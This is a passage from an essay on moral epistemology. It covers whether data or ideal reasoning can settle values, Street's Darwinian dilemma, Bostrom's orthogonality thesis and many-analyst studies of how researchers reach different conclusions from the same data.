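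Even perfectly rational people can also behave the same way while holding different values. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 50% chance that a lobster's pain matters as much as a dog's, and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Quentin is certain that it matters half as much as a dog's. If both act on the expected value, they will pay the same amount to spare a lobster. But a good argument that a lobster's pain matters as much as a dog's could double what Priya will pay without changing what Quentin will pay. To tell them apart, we would need to know how they would respond to arguments they have never heard.

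### Whether a reasoner can fill the gaps in moral data

Human data will always leave out some cases. Someone who thinks all pain matters and someone who thinks only the pain of mammals matters can agree about every dog and cat but disagree about lobsters. If nobody had asked about lobsters, a reasoner would have to work out the answer from judgments about other animals.

Shared evidence often settles questions of fact. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world" and that lies do not fit into it. He was explaining how language models, which learn to predict text, might overcome gaps and mistakes in their training text. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth*, Queloz (2025) asks whether truths about values form this kind of web.

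He illustrates the web of facts with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid has a single X, in the middle row of the first column. The truths about this grid include that it has exactly one X, that the X is not in the top or bottom row, that it is not in the third column, and that it is not in the middle square of the third column. If you lose the claim that the X is not in the third column, you can recover it from the others. The X must be in the middle row, and it isn't in the middle square of the third column, so it isn't in the third column.

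The web can also expose mistakes. A detective may believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, but if the story conflicts with a train timetable, the detective has reason to doubt everything else they said.

Queloz argues that values may not fit together like this. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who thought that there are many values and that some conflict. Liberty can conflict with equality, and truthfulness with kindness. Pluralists also think that these values are often incommensurable, meaning there is no common unit for measuring them and no general rule for choosing between them. It can still be reasonable to think that one matters more in a particular case.

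A conflict between values need not mean that anyone has made a mistake, unlike a conflict between two beliefs about geography, where at least one must be wrong. If you hurt a friend by telling her the truth, you may think you did the right thing and still feel you owe her an apology. A pluralist would consider this regret appropriate because kindness still mattered, even though honesty mattered more.

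The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that scientific truths do not form a single system either, and that science is a patchwork of models that apply to different things. Queloz replies that these models still describe the same material world, and that each field of science contains many truths that fit together. He doubts that anything similar lies behind our values, which come from a mixture of traditions that nobody designed to be consistent.

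Queloz probably overstates how inconsistent values are. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to tell her" can both be true, just as a car can have a good engine and bad brakes. There would be a contradiction only if, all things considered, you ought both to tell her and not to tell her. Pluralists who believe in real moral dilemmas think this sometimes happens, but other pluralists do not.

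His point about filling gaps doesn't depend on contradictions, though. If no general rule determines how much honesty matters compared with kindness, we may not be able to infer from one conversation which will matter more in the next. But even pluralists can make some moral inferences. If boiling a lobster is wrong only because of its pain, and a crab feels the same pain, then boiling the crab is wrong too unless the cases differ in some other way. Utilitarians would go further and say all values can be measured in units of well-being, so the argument will not persuade anyone who rejects pluralism.

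It also does not show that human *judgments* are hard to predict. People might weigh honesty against kindness in regular ways even if there is no correct way to weigh them. Queloz accepts that a program could in principle learn to predict which considerations a person would find relevant. But he thinks the person would still have to decide what to do, especially in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting may know everything relevant about both and find neither better overall. Two people could agree about the value of each career and still reasonably choose differently.

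Some philosophers have proposed AI advisers that learn from a particular user's values. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025), a published commentary on Queloz's paper, opposes this kind of adviser. Dana's case suggests one difficulty. An adviser that learned from her past choices might remind her to buy cigarettes unless it knew which of those choices were mistakes.

### Rivelli's ethical no-free-lunch principle

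In *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* (IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI*, 2025), Luca Rivelli argues more broadly that no machine could learn ethics from data alone, because people would always have to choose some of its ethical assumptions. He gives three reasons and thinks any one of them would be enough.

The first is Hume's gap. A self-driving car trained on aggressive drivers will learn to drive aggressively, and nothing in the data shows that it should do otherwise. Rivelli thinks that books about ethics don't solve the problem, because the machine can learn from a sentence such as "lying is wrong" only that somebody wrote it. If the books contain conflicting theories, the data give the machine no reason to choose one, and people who remove the conflicting theories first are making that choice themselves.

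This is right about what the data entail, but the books could still be evidence that lying is wrong if their authors are at all reliable. As with Priya and Quentin's survey about lobsters, it is hard to decide how reliable the authors are, and the books alone can't settle that.

The second reason comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, from which Rivelli concludes that a machine needs assumptions from its designers and that these assumptions will have ethical consequences. In one of his examples, a hospital program warns doctors only when it estimates at least an 80% chance that a patient is at high risk. This avoids false alarms but may miss people who are seriously ill.

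The example shows that designers can make ethical choices in technical work, as Heather Douglas argued about the rat livers. The theorems themselves show less, because the assumptions a learner needs don't have to be ethical. Sterkenburg's objection to Johnson applies here too.

Rivelli's third reason is the "ought–is gap", the difficulty of putting abstract principles into practice. He argues that applying principles requires listening to the people affected by a decision, trying things out and correcting mistakes. He admits that this reason is the weakest of the three, since a machine that kept learning from people might overcome part of the gap. But what it learned from them would also be data, so this reason seems to show that a fixed set of texts is not enough, rather than that data could never be enough.

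Children also learn about right and wrong from how people behave and what people tell them. They don't start by choosing an ethical theory, and nobody chose the dispositions that evolution gave them. So Rivelli's argument supports the claim that a learner needs some assumptions from outside its data, but not the claim that a person must deliberately choose them. In a machine, engineers choose many of the assumptions, even if only by keeping the default settings.

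## Whether ideal reasoners would agree on values

Evolution and upbringing give people dispositions they never chose, so two learners with different histories might draw different moral lessons from the same data. Real learners can also disagree because they get facts wrong or reason badly. To rule out these causes, philosophers imagine ideal reasoners, who know every relevant fact and make no mistakes, and ask whether they would still want different things.

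### Smith's argument for convergence

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they would want the same things. His argument starts from what it means to have a reason:

1. You have a reason to do something if you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational.
2. When people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume that the question has one answer for everybody in the same circumstances.
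3. It can have one answer only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in those circumstances.
4. So if there are any reasons, all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

The circumstances can include your tastes. Someone who likes wine may have a reason to go to a wine bar that a beer drinker doesn't have, but fully rational people would agree about where each drinker should go.

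The second step is about what people assume, and they could be wrong. Smith accepts this, and says that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of this kind and no moral facts. He is optimistic that they would, because people who argue about morality have often come to agree, as they did about slavery, and because many lasting disagreements involve somebody who defers to an authority instead of thinking the question through.

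For Smith, being fully rational also means having desires that fit together, much as principles and judgments do in reflective equilibrium. Suppose Priya wants dogs, cats and horses not to suffer. She could unify these desires by wanting no animal to suffer, which would cover lobsters. Quentin starts with the same three desires but unifies them by wanting no companion animal to suffer, which would not cover lobsters. Both have coherent desires, and neither is mistaken about any facts.

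Smith would have to say that one of them is less rational. He could say that Quentin's distinction is arbitrary, because an animal's pain is just as intense whether or not it is a pet. Many people would agree, but those who disagree about lobsters will probably also disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. In papers published in 2013, Smith looked for a firmer basis and argued that some desires, such as not wanting to interfere with other people's reasoning, are part of being an ideal agent.

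### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard had already tried to find morality in the nature of agency. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by relying on some description of themselves that they value, such as being a parent, a doctor or a friend. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
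3. Someone with no practical identity would have no reason to do anything, so anyone who acts must value having one.
4. We need practical identities because we are beings who reflect on what to do. So anyone who values a practical identity must also value their own humanity, by which Korsgaard means this capacity to reflect and choose.
5. Reasons are public. If my humanity gives me reasons, it gives you reasons too, and your humanity gives me reasons.
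6. So anyone who acts must, to be consistent, value everyone's humanity.

If this argument works, evidence about the world doesn't have to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because people accept the basis of morality whenever they act.

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Korsgaard compares reasons with the meanings of words, which nobody can keep entirely private. If you are hurting me and I ask how you would like it, you can't hear my words as mere noise, and she thinks you will then see that I have given you a reason to stop. But people often understand each other's reasons without sharing them, as when I know exactly why you want a painting at an auction and still bid against you.

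The philosopher G. A. Cohen tested the argument with a Mafioso who values himself as a man of strength and honour, and whose code requires him to kill. The first three steps seem to give him a reason to kill. Korsgaard replied that if he kept reflecting, he would see that he must value humanity and give up this role. Her reply is consistent, but it relies on the disputed later steps.

### Why be an agent?

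David Enoch raised a different objection in 2006. He imagines a "shmagent", who does almost everything an agent does but lacks whatever commitment is essential to agency. Even if Korsgaard is right that agents must value humanity, the shmagent could ask why he should care that he isn't a real agent. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces around without trying to win isn't really playing chess, but this gives him no reason to try to win unless he has a reason to play.

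Philosophers who share Korsgaard's approach, called constitutivists, answer that you can't choose to stop being an agent the way you can choose to stop playing chess, because choosing is itself an exercise of agency. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which only an agent does.

Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to win it. If someone forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you could still wonder whether checkmate mattered. This seems right, though constitutivists can say that anyone who wonders this is at least looking for reasons, and so accepts whatever looking for reasons involves.

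Constitutivists have a harder time showing that agency involves morality. The Mafioso asks for reasons, compares plans and feels ashamed when he breaks his code, so he seems to be an agent by any ordinary standard. If agency requires more than this, he may be only a shmagent, and constitutivists must again answer Enoch's question of why he should be an agent instead. Otherwise, agency is inescapable but doesn't seem to rule out being a Mafioso.

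### Whether moral truths are like mathematical ones

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks or wants. Many of them compare these claims to mathematics, since people seem to learn about numbers by thinking rather than by observing them. The argument for agreement is then:

1. Some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. People can discover these truths by careful thought, as they discover mathematical ones.
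3. Ideal reasoners think as carefully as possible.
4. So ideal reasoners would discover the same moral truths and agree about them.

Derek Parfit, who thought that the main moral theories converge, claimed that people would also have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. But this claim becomes true by definition if our only evidence that something has distorted a person's judgment is that they disagree with us.

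Mathematicians agree so much because they can check each other's proofs line by line, but every proof starts from axioms. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it. Experts who accept the same theorems still disagree about whether it is true, or whether the question even has an answer. Their disagreement doesn't make arithmetic a matter of opinion. But basic moral principles may be more like the continuum hypothesis than like 7 + 5 = 12, because philosophers have no agreed axioms from which to prove them.

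The realist argument shows only that ideal reasoners would have the same moral beliefs. To show that they would have the same values, realists also need to claim that anyone who recognises a moral truth will care about it.

### Hume and the ideally coherent Caligula

David Hume denied that reason could produce agreement about what to want. He thought we use reason to discover what is true or false, and a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. On his view, a desire can be called unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief, as when you want to drink a glass of petrol that you think is gin, or if it leads you to choose a means that won't work. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

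Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts, has perfectly coherent desires, and never makes a mistake about how to satisfy them. Sharon Street, who defends a view close to Hume's, accepts that he would have a reason to torture people. She thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, and his values don't count against torture. She adds that real people are nothing like him, so we shouldn't expect to meet anyone with his reasons.

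Smith and Korsgaard have to say that Caligula is irrational. Korsgaard, for example, thinks that if he values his own capacity to choose, consistency requires him to value his victims' capacity too. They can also say that the example assumes what it should prove. We can describe someone who makes no mistakes and believes that 7 + 5 = 13, but no such person could exist, because that belief is a mistake. The two sides disagree about whether Caligula makes a mistake, so we can't settle the question by stipulating that he doesn't.

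Parfit's example of a strange preference is less horrible and so may be easier to judge. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, but Street defended it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her defence, grants her point that if his preferences flip at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. He would then seem more like two people who want different things than one person making a mistake.

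### Darwin's bees and Street's dilemma

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any social animal that became as intelligent as humans would develop a conscience, but not necessarily one like ours. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

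Some of this difference might come from circumstances. In autumn, worker bees drive out or kill the males, which eat food that the hive needs for the winter. Humans and intelligent bees might both accept that a community may do what it must to survive, but apply this principle to different facts. But this wouldn't explain why the bees would consider the killing a sacred duty, while humans in a famine would at least feel torn about killing.

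*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) uses evolution's influence on our values to argue against moral realism. People in most cultures think they have reasons to survive, help their families and return favours. A creature that thought the opposite would jump off cliffs and attack its own children, so it would leave few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped our moral beliefs indirectly, through simpler tendencies like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. If we had evolved like lions, a male might feel he ought to kill the cubs of other males, and if we had evolved like social insects, we might hardly care about our own survival except when it helped the group.

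Street then asks how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We could have ended up with true moral beliefs, but only by an enormous coincidence.

A realist might say that we have used reasoning to correct evolution's influence on our moral judgments. Street replies that we can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which evolution also influenced. If most of them are false, making them consistent won't bring us closer to the truth. Her reply adds an evolutionary explanation of our prejudices to the older objection that reflective equilibrium only makes those prejudices fit together.

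The realist's other option is to say that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths, because knowing them was useful. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. She argues that the belief that you should return favours helped our ancestors because it made them return favours, which led others to help them again. She compares such beliefs to the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot stove. The belief would make people return favours whether or not it was true, so we don't need moral truths to explain why people hold it. Gilbert Harman had made a similar argument about our judgement that it is wrong to set a cat on fire.

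### Replies to Street

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists, including Enoch, look for a relation that doesn't involve tracking. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favours creatures that think survival is good, because thinking so helps them to survive. On this view, their belief is true, although its truth did not cause them to hold it. These creatures might then reason from this belief to other moral truths.

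Critics complain that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to explain how we could know moral truths. He can answer that we also rely on our eyes when we study how eyes work. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof without assumptions. But intelligent bees could give a similar explanation of why it is good to kill one's brothers, and they would find it just as convincing.

Some philosophers think Street's argument would also undermine reasons for belief, because evolution shaped how we respond to evidence as well as what we value. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, describes a common objection that it would be crazy to conclude that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street has accepted this conclusion in other work. The cases also seem to differ, because evolution can explain why our beliefs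 about our surroundings are mostly true, as with the visual system's assumption about light, but it can do the same for moral beliefs only if the tracking account works.

The debate has continued over the "relaxed" realism of T. M. Scanlon, who thinks each subject has its own standards of truth, so claims about reasons can be true without describing anything that affects the physical world. *Reason monolithism* (*Theoria*, 2023) argues that Scanlon doesn't need a tracking relation and so avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, but that his view faces another version.

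If Street is right, we should expect humans to agree about a good deal because they share an evolutionary history, but we have no reason to expect every possible reasoner to agree. Her argument doesn't refute realism if realists can accept that our moral beliefs are unreliable. But such realists could hardly be confident that human reflection would lead to the moral truth.

### The orthogonality thesis

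*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes the idea that reasoning well doesn't determine what you want. Its orthogonality thesis is that an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might want only to make paperclips, calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

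Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A chess program shows why this skill might be independent of the goal. The program searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for the quickest way to lose, and improving the search will make the program lose faster.

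Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* compares the thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but says the thesis is narrower because it is about problem-solving ability and goals. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs.

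The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with moral realism. If someone can know a moral truth without being motivated by it, a machine could know that making paperclips is wrong and go on making them. Many realists think that nobody could fully understand a moral truth without caring about it. Bostrom replies that this understanding might require some capacity that a brilliant planner could lack. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

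*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same man to question whether people should take the thesis for granted, though its author thinks the thesis might be true. Bostrom's definition of intelligence answers much of this objection, but under that definition the thesis implies less about ideal reasoners than it first appears to. Smith and Korsgaard are talking about fully rational agents, and they could accept that a clever planner might not be fully rational.

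Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related criticism in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that a standard argument for the danger of AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is about skill at achieving given goals, but the prediction that machines will surpass us in every way is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. Hume's defenders can reply that a machine might think about its goals and still keep them, because it would have to judge them by some standard, which might be how many paperclips they produce. Still, the criticism shows that we can't assume a mind that reflects as we do will accept its goals without question, as a chess program accepts its scores.

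### Arguments that would convince any mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would convince every possible mind. He first argues that a description a trillion bits long can take 2 to the power of a trillion forms, so a claim about all the minds we could describe this way has that many chances to be false.

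His main argument starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system. Suppose a mind agrees with an argument when one of its transistors switches to +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind with a device that switches that transistor to −3 volts at the same moment. Nothing in the argument could stop the device from working. He concludes that whether an argument compels agreement depends on the mind that hears it.

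Yudkowsky says the same about learning from evidence. After drawing four red balls and one white one from a barrel, someone who began by considering all proportions of red equally likely will give the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind could obey Bayes' rule and still give it a 2/7 chance, as if each red ball made white more likely. This is coherent because any rule for predicting the next ball from the earlier ones defines a prior. The prior probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the rule gives each ball in turn.

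A reader suggested giving a machine a lot of information about what humans think is right and wrong, and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked how it would know what "correct" meant, and where the code that made the judgment would come from. The reader replied that if we already knew the code, the machine wouldn't be smarter than us. Both have a point, since the machine must start with some way of learning, but its programmers, like parents, don't have to know in advance where it will lead.

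The same argument applies to arithmetic. Someone could build a calculator that displays 13 whenever we ask for 7 + 5, and no proof would change its output. We would conclude that the calculator was faulty, not that arithmetic was subjective. So the existence of a mind that rejects every moral argument doesn't show that there are no moral truths, or that the mind is reasoning well. Yudkowsky would accept the first of these two points, because he concludes that objectivity can't depend on persuading every physically possible mind.

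### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claims about which minds could exist don't tell us how likely any particular kind of mind is. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's later book, likewise stresses that he is discussing how someone *could* program a machine. Most possible arrangements of the letters in this sentence are gibberish, but that doesn't make a writer likely to produce gibberish. To predict a mind's values, we need to know how it came to exist.

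Bostrom himself makes predictions this way. Because intelligent aliens would also have evolved, he wouldn't be surprised if they cared about food, injury and their offspring, or if a social species resented members who took without giving. He thinks a computer copy of a human brain might inherit the person's values, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. He also says it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal than one with human values, but this 2012 guess about engineering doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

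The thesis implies that a machine that learns in a human-like way from human data could have almost any goal, but not that it is likely to have an inhuman one. We also can't infer that it will share our values just because it has learned to predict our moral judgments. Yudkowsky remarks, partly as a joke, that some arguments might persuade any human with an intact brain. If so, their effect on the machine depends on whether it resembles us in whatever way makes them work.

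### Whether better reflection would bring people together

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether real people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree about what makes the future good. In widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, most people with power would reach the correct moral view and want to act on it. They would also want to do what is best whatever that turns out to be, and would change their plans if they learned that something else was better. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of convergence is unlikely even in reasonably good conditions, where nothing, such as an irreversible early decision, stops people from achieving a very good future once they want to.

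They argue that the agreement we see today is weak evidence that ideal reasoners would agree on values. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks we should satisfy people's preferences can both support better hospitals. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in a state of constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might consider nearly worthless. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government.

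Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same place must still be close together after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. If two people start together and each take n one-metre steps in random directions, they typically end up √(2n) metres apart, which is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000.

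However, good arguments might pull people in the same direction. Suppose that before each random step, both people move a tenth of the way towards the same tree. The typical distance between them then levels off at about 3 metres, however long they walk. So the comparison with walking doesn't show that reflection drives people apart. That depends on whether anything pulls them together, as realists think moral truth does.

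Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but they think the correct morality would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, those who suspect that acting morally would be very demanding may prefer not to find out what is right, just as many people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they don't, people may find out and carry on as before. This is a good reason to doubt that real people would converge, but it doesn't refute Smith, because an ideal reasoner wouldn't avoid the truth.

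If there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, "accurate" has to mean something else, such as matching what you would want after ideal reflection. In that case, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach the same values. To do so, even two people who want to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are happiest, including some that nobody has ever had. They would also need to reflect in similar ways. One person might give up an intuition to get a simpler theory, while another keeps the intuition. One might also be willing to end up with values that would horrify the other's present self.

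In the notes in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which collects this essay and others in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill answer several objections. Smith might say that there is one correct way to idealise someone's desires. They reply that people who doubt that there are objective moral truths have no reason to accept an objectively correct way of reflecting either. Others suggest that everyone could converge on the experiences that minds find most attractive, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people also value sad films and exhausting exercise. Some readers expected that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this desire would help, but compare the readers' expectation to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

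Most surprisingly, they think the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs has become less plausible. If shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one kind of future, humans will agree only if something outside them, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, leads them to. It might then lead many aliens and machines to the same values.

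Whether ideal reasoners would agree enough on values depends heavily on how much agreement Moorhouse and MacAskill require. They count a future as mostly great only if it achieves at least half the value of the best one we could realistically hope for, and they believe that very few futures do. People who could never agree on the best possible experience might still agree that nobody should torture children and that nobody should starve while others have plenty. Shared human preferences could be enough for that kind of agreement, even if a mind with a very different history rejected it. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. For example, people who want to preserve nature could keep the Earth while those who want to create as many happy lives as possible settle distant galaxies, and neither group would have to persuade the other.

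## Experiments that give many analysts the same data

Psychologists can give people the same evidence and see whether it brings them closer together, though their subjects are ordinary people rather than ideal reasoners. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1979. They had 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, read about two studies of whether it deters murder.

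The psychologists had made up both studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Every student read one result that supported deterrence and one that contradicted it. For half of them, the before-and-after comparison supported deterrence, and for the other half, the comparison of neighbouring states did.

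Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the study that agreed with them was better done and more convincing. This can't be because supporters trusted one of the methods more, since each method gave the welcome result to half of them. By the end, both groups said they held their original positions more strongly than before, and their reported beliefs about deterrence had also moved apart.

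Later experiments suggest that people do judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, as Lord and his colleagues found, but it is doubtful that mixed evidence usually drives people apart. Lord and his colleagues had asked the students how much their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, people again said that they had become more extreme, but their attitudes before and after showed little sign of it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found in 1996 that only a minority of people polarized. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three much larger experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, in which people on both sides tended to move slightly in the direction of whatever evidence they received.

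### When it is rational to move apart

Even if the students did polarize, they may not have been irrational. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in 2014 that two people who obey Bayes' rule can both become more confident of opposite views after seeing the same data. For this to happen, they must disagree about how likely the data would be under each hypothesis, as the two polling experts did. They may disagree because they differ on something else that affects the data, such as whether the researchers are biased.

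Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks it is 80% likely to deter murder. She also thinks most criminologists oppose it and lean towards finding no effect, so she expects a study to report deterrence 50% of the time if the effect is real and only 10% of the time if it isn't. A favourable study multiplies her odds by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Reading one of each multiplies her odds by about 2.8, which raises her confidence from 80% to 92%.

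An opponent starts at 20% and thinks criminologists lean the other way. He expects a study to report deterrence 90% of the time if the effect is real and 50% of the time if it isn't. The two studies multiply his odds by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which lowers his probability from 20% to 8%. Both have followed the rule and satisfy Nielsen and Stewart's condition for moving in opposite directions.

Jern and his colleagues used diagrams of how hypotheses, data and other factors influence one another to work out when this can happen. In their own experiment, people tended to change their minds in the directions the theory predicts. This is a good reason not to treat every case of polarization as a failure of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the Stanford students reasoned this way. They might have decided that criminologists were biased only after reading a result they disliked. To rule that out, we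 would have to ask people about criminologists before showing them any results.

### Twenty-nine teams and one set of red cards

In a many-analyst study, researchers receive the same raw data and analyze it themselves, unlike the students, who read about other people's findings. In an influential study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

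Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Estimates of the odds of a red card for players with darker skin ranged from 11% lower than for players with lighter skin to nearly three times as high.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, blame much of this spread on an unclear question. For example, one team might compare all players, while another compares only players in the same position. If players with darker skin more often play in positions where fouls are common, both teams could be right about what they measured. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a precise question and an explicit account of what causes what, the results varied only a little.

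Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore like the dispute over polygamy, in which two societies may be judging different things. But someone still has to decide which precise question to ask, because "are referees biased?" can be made precise in more than one way.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis about immigration

In a larger experiment published in 2022, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke asked 73 teams, made up of 161 researchers in total, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and healthcare. Each team received the same immigration figures and the same surveys from 31 mostly rich countries. The surveys asked six questions about what governments should provide.

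The organisers promised authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. The teams also had to submit a plan before running their main analyses. They could add other data about the countries, so their evidence was not quite identical.

When the estimates from 1,253 statistical models were weighted so that each team counted equally, about a quarter showed a significant negative effect of immigration on support for social policies. About 17% showed a significant positive effect, and the rest showed no significant effect. The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They supported the hypothesis in 23, rejected it in 54, and judged in 12 that these data could not test it. Teams that rejected the hypothesis had usually found no clear effect, rather than the opposite effect.

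Breznau and his colleagues then tried to explain the variation. They recorded the researchers' expertise and beliefs, along with 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. Their best model based on these factors left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

The differences must still come from the teams' choices, because a computer that runs the same code on the same data will normally give the same estimate. But choices can matter in combination without mattering separately. Suppose that measuring immigration by the number of foreign-born residents gives a negative estimate if you include all countries and a positive one if you include only rich countries, while measuring it by yearly arrivals does the reverse. You could then predict whether the estimate will be positive only by knowing both choices.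 Breznau and his colleagues did look for combinations, but with only 71 teams reporting estimates, they couldn't test many at once.

The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. So even teams with similar estimates sometimes disagreed about whether they had confirmed the hypothesis.

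### Whether the teams' politics shaped their estimates

The 2022 analysis found no clear link between researchers' views on immigration and their results. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and concluded that there was a link. Before starting, each researcher had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to classify nine of the 71 teams with estimates as anti-immigration, 31 as pro-immigration and the rest as moderate.

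The pro-immigration teams estimated an average standardised effect of 0.014 on public support, the moderates −0.008 and the anti-immigration teams −0.019. The gap of 0.033 between the two extremes is small. But when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's academic discipline, size and experience, it grew to 0.085, enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. Adjusting for discipline accounted for most of the increase.

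They traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure
- whether to count immigrants already in a country or yearly arrivals
- whether to model variation between countries and years separately
- whether to include every country
- whether to use the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that gave the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. Borjas and Breznau calculate that the five choices account for 68% of the gap between the two sides' estimates. However, when only one side used a combination, the combination's average came entirely from that side's estimates, so the 68% may partly result from how it was calculated.

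They also explain why the first analysis missed the pattern. It adjusted for the teams' statistical choices, which would hide the influence of politics if politics affects the estimates through those choices. Similarly, we would miss much of the harm done by smoking if we compared smokers with non-smokers only among people who already had lung cancer.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but reject the conclusion. They say that an oddity in the coding excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the pattern. When they put these back, the link with politics was no longer statistically significant. They also criticise how the estimates were constructed and weighted. When they made these choices as an earlier paper on the experiment had, the link again disappeared.

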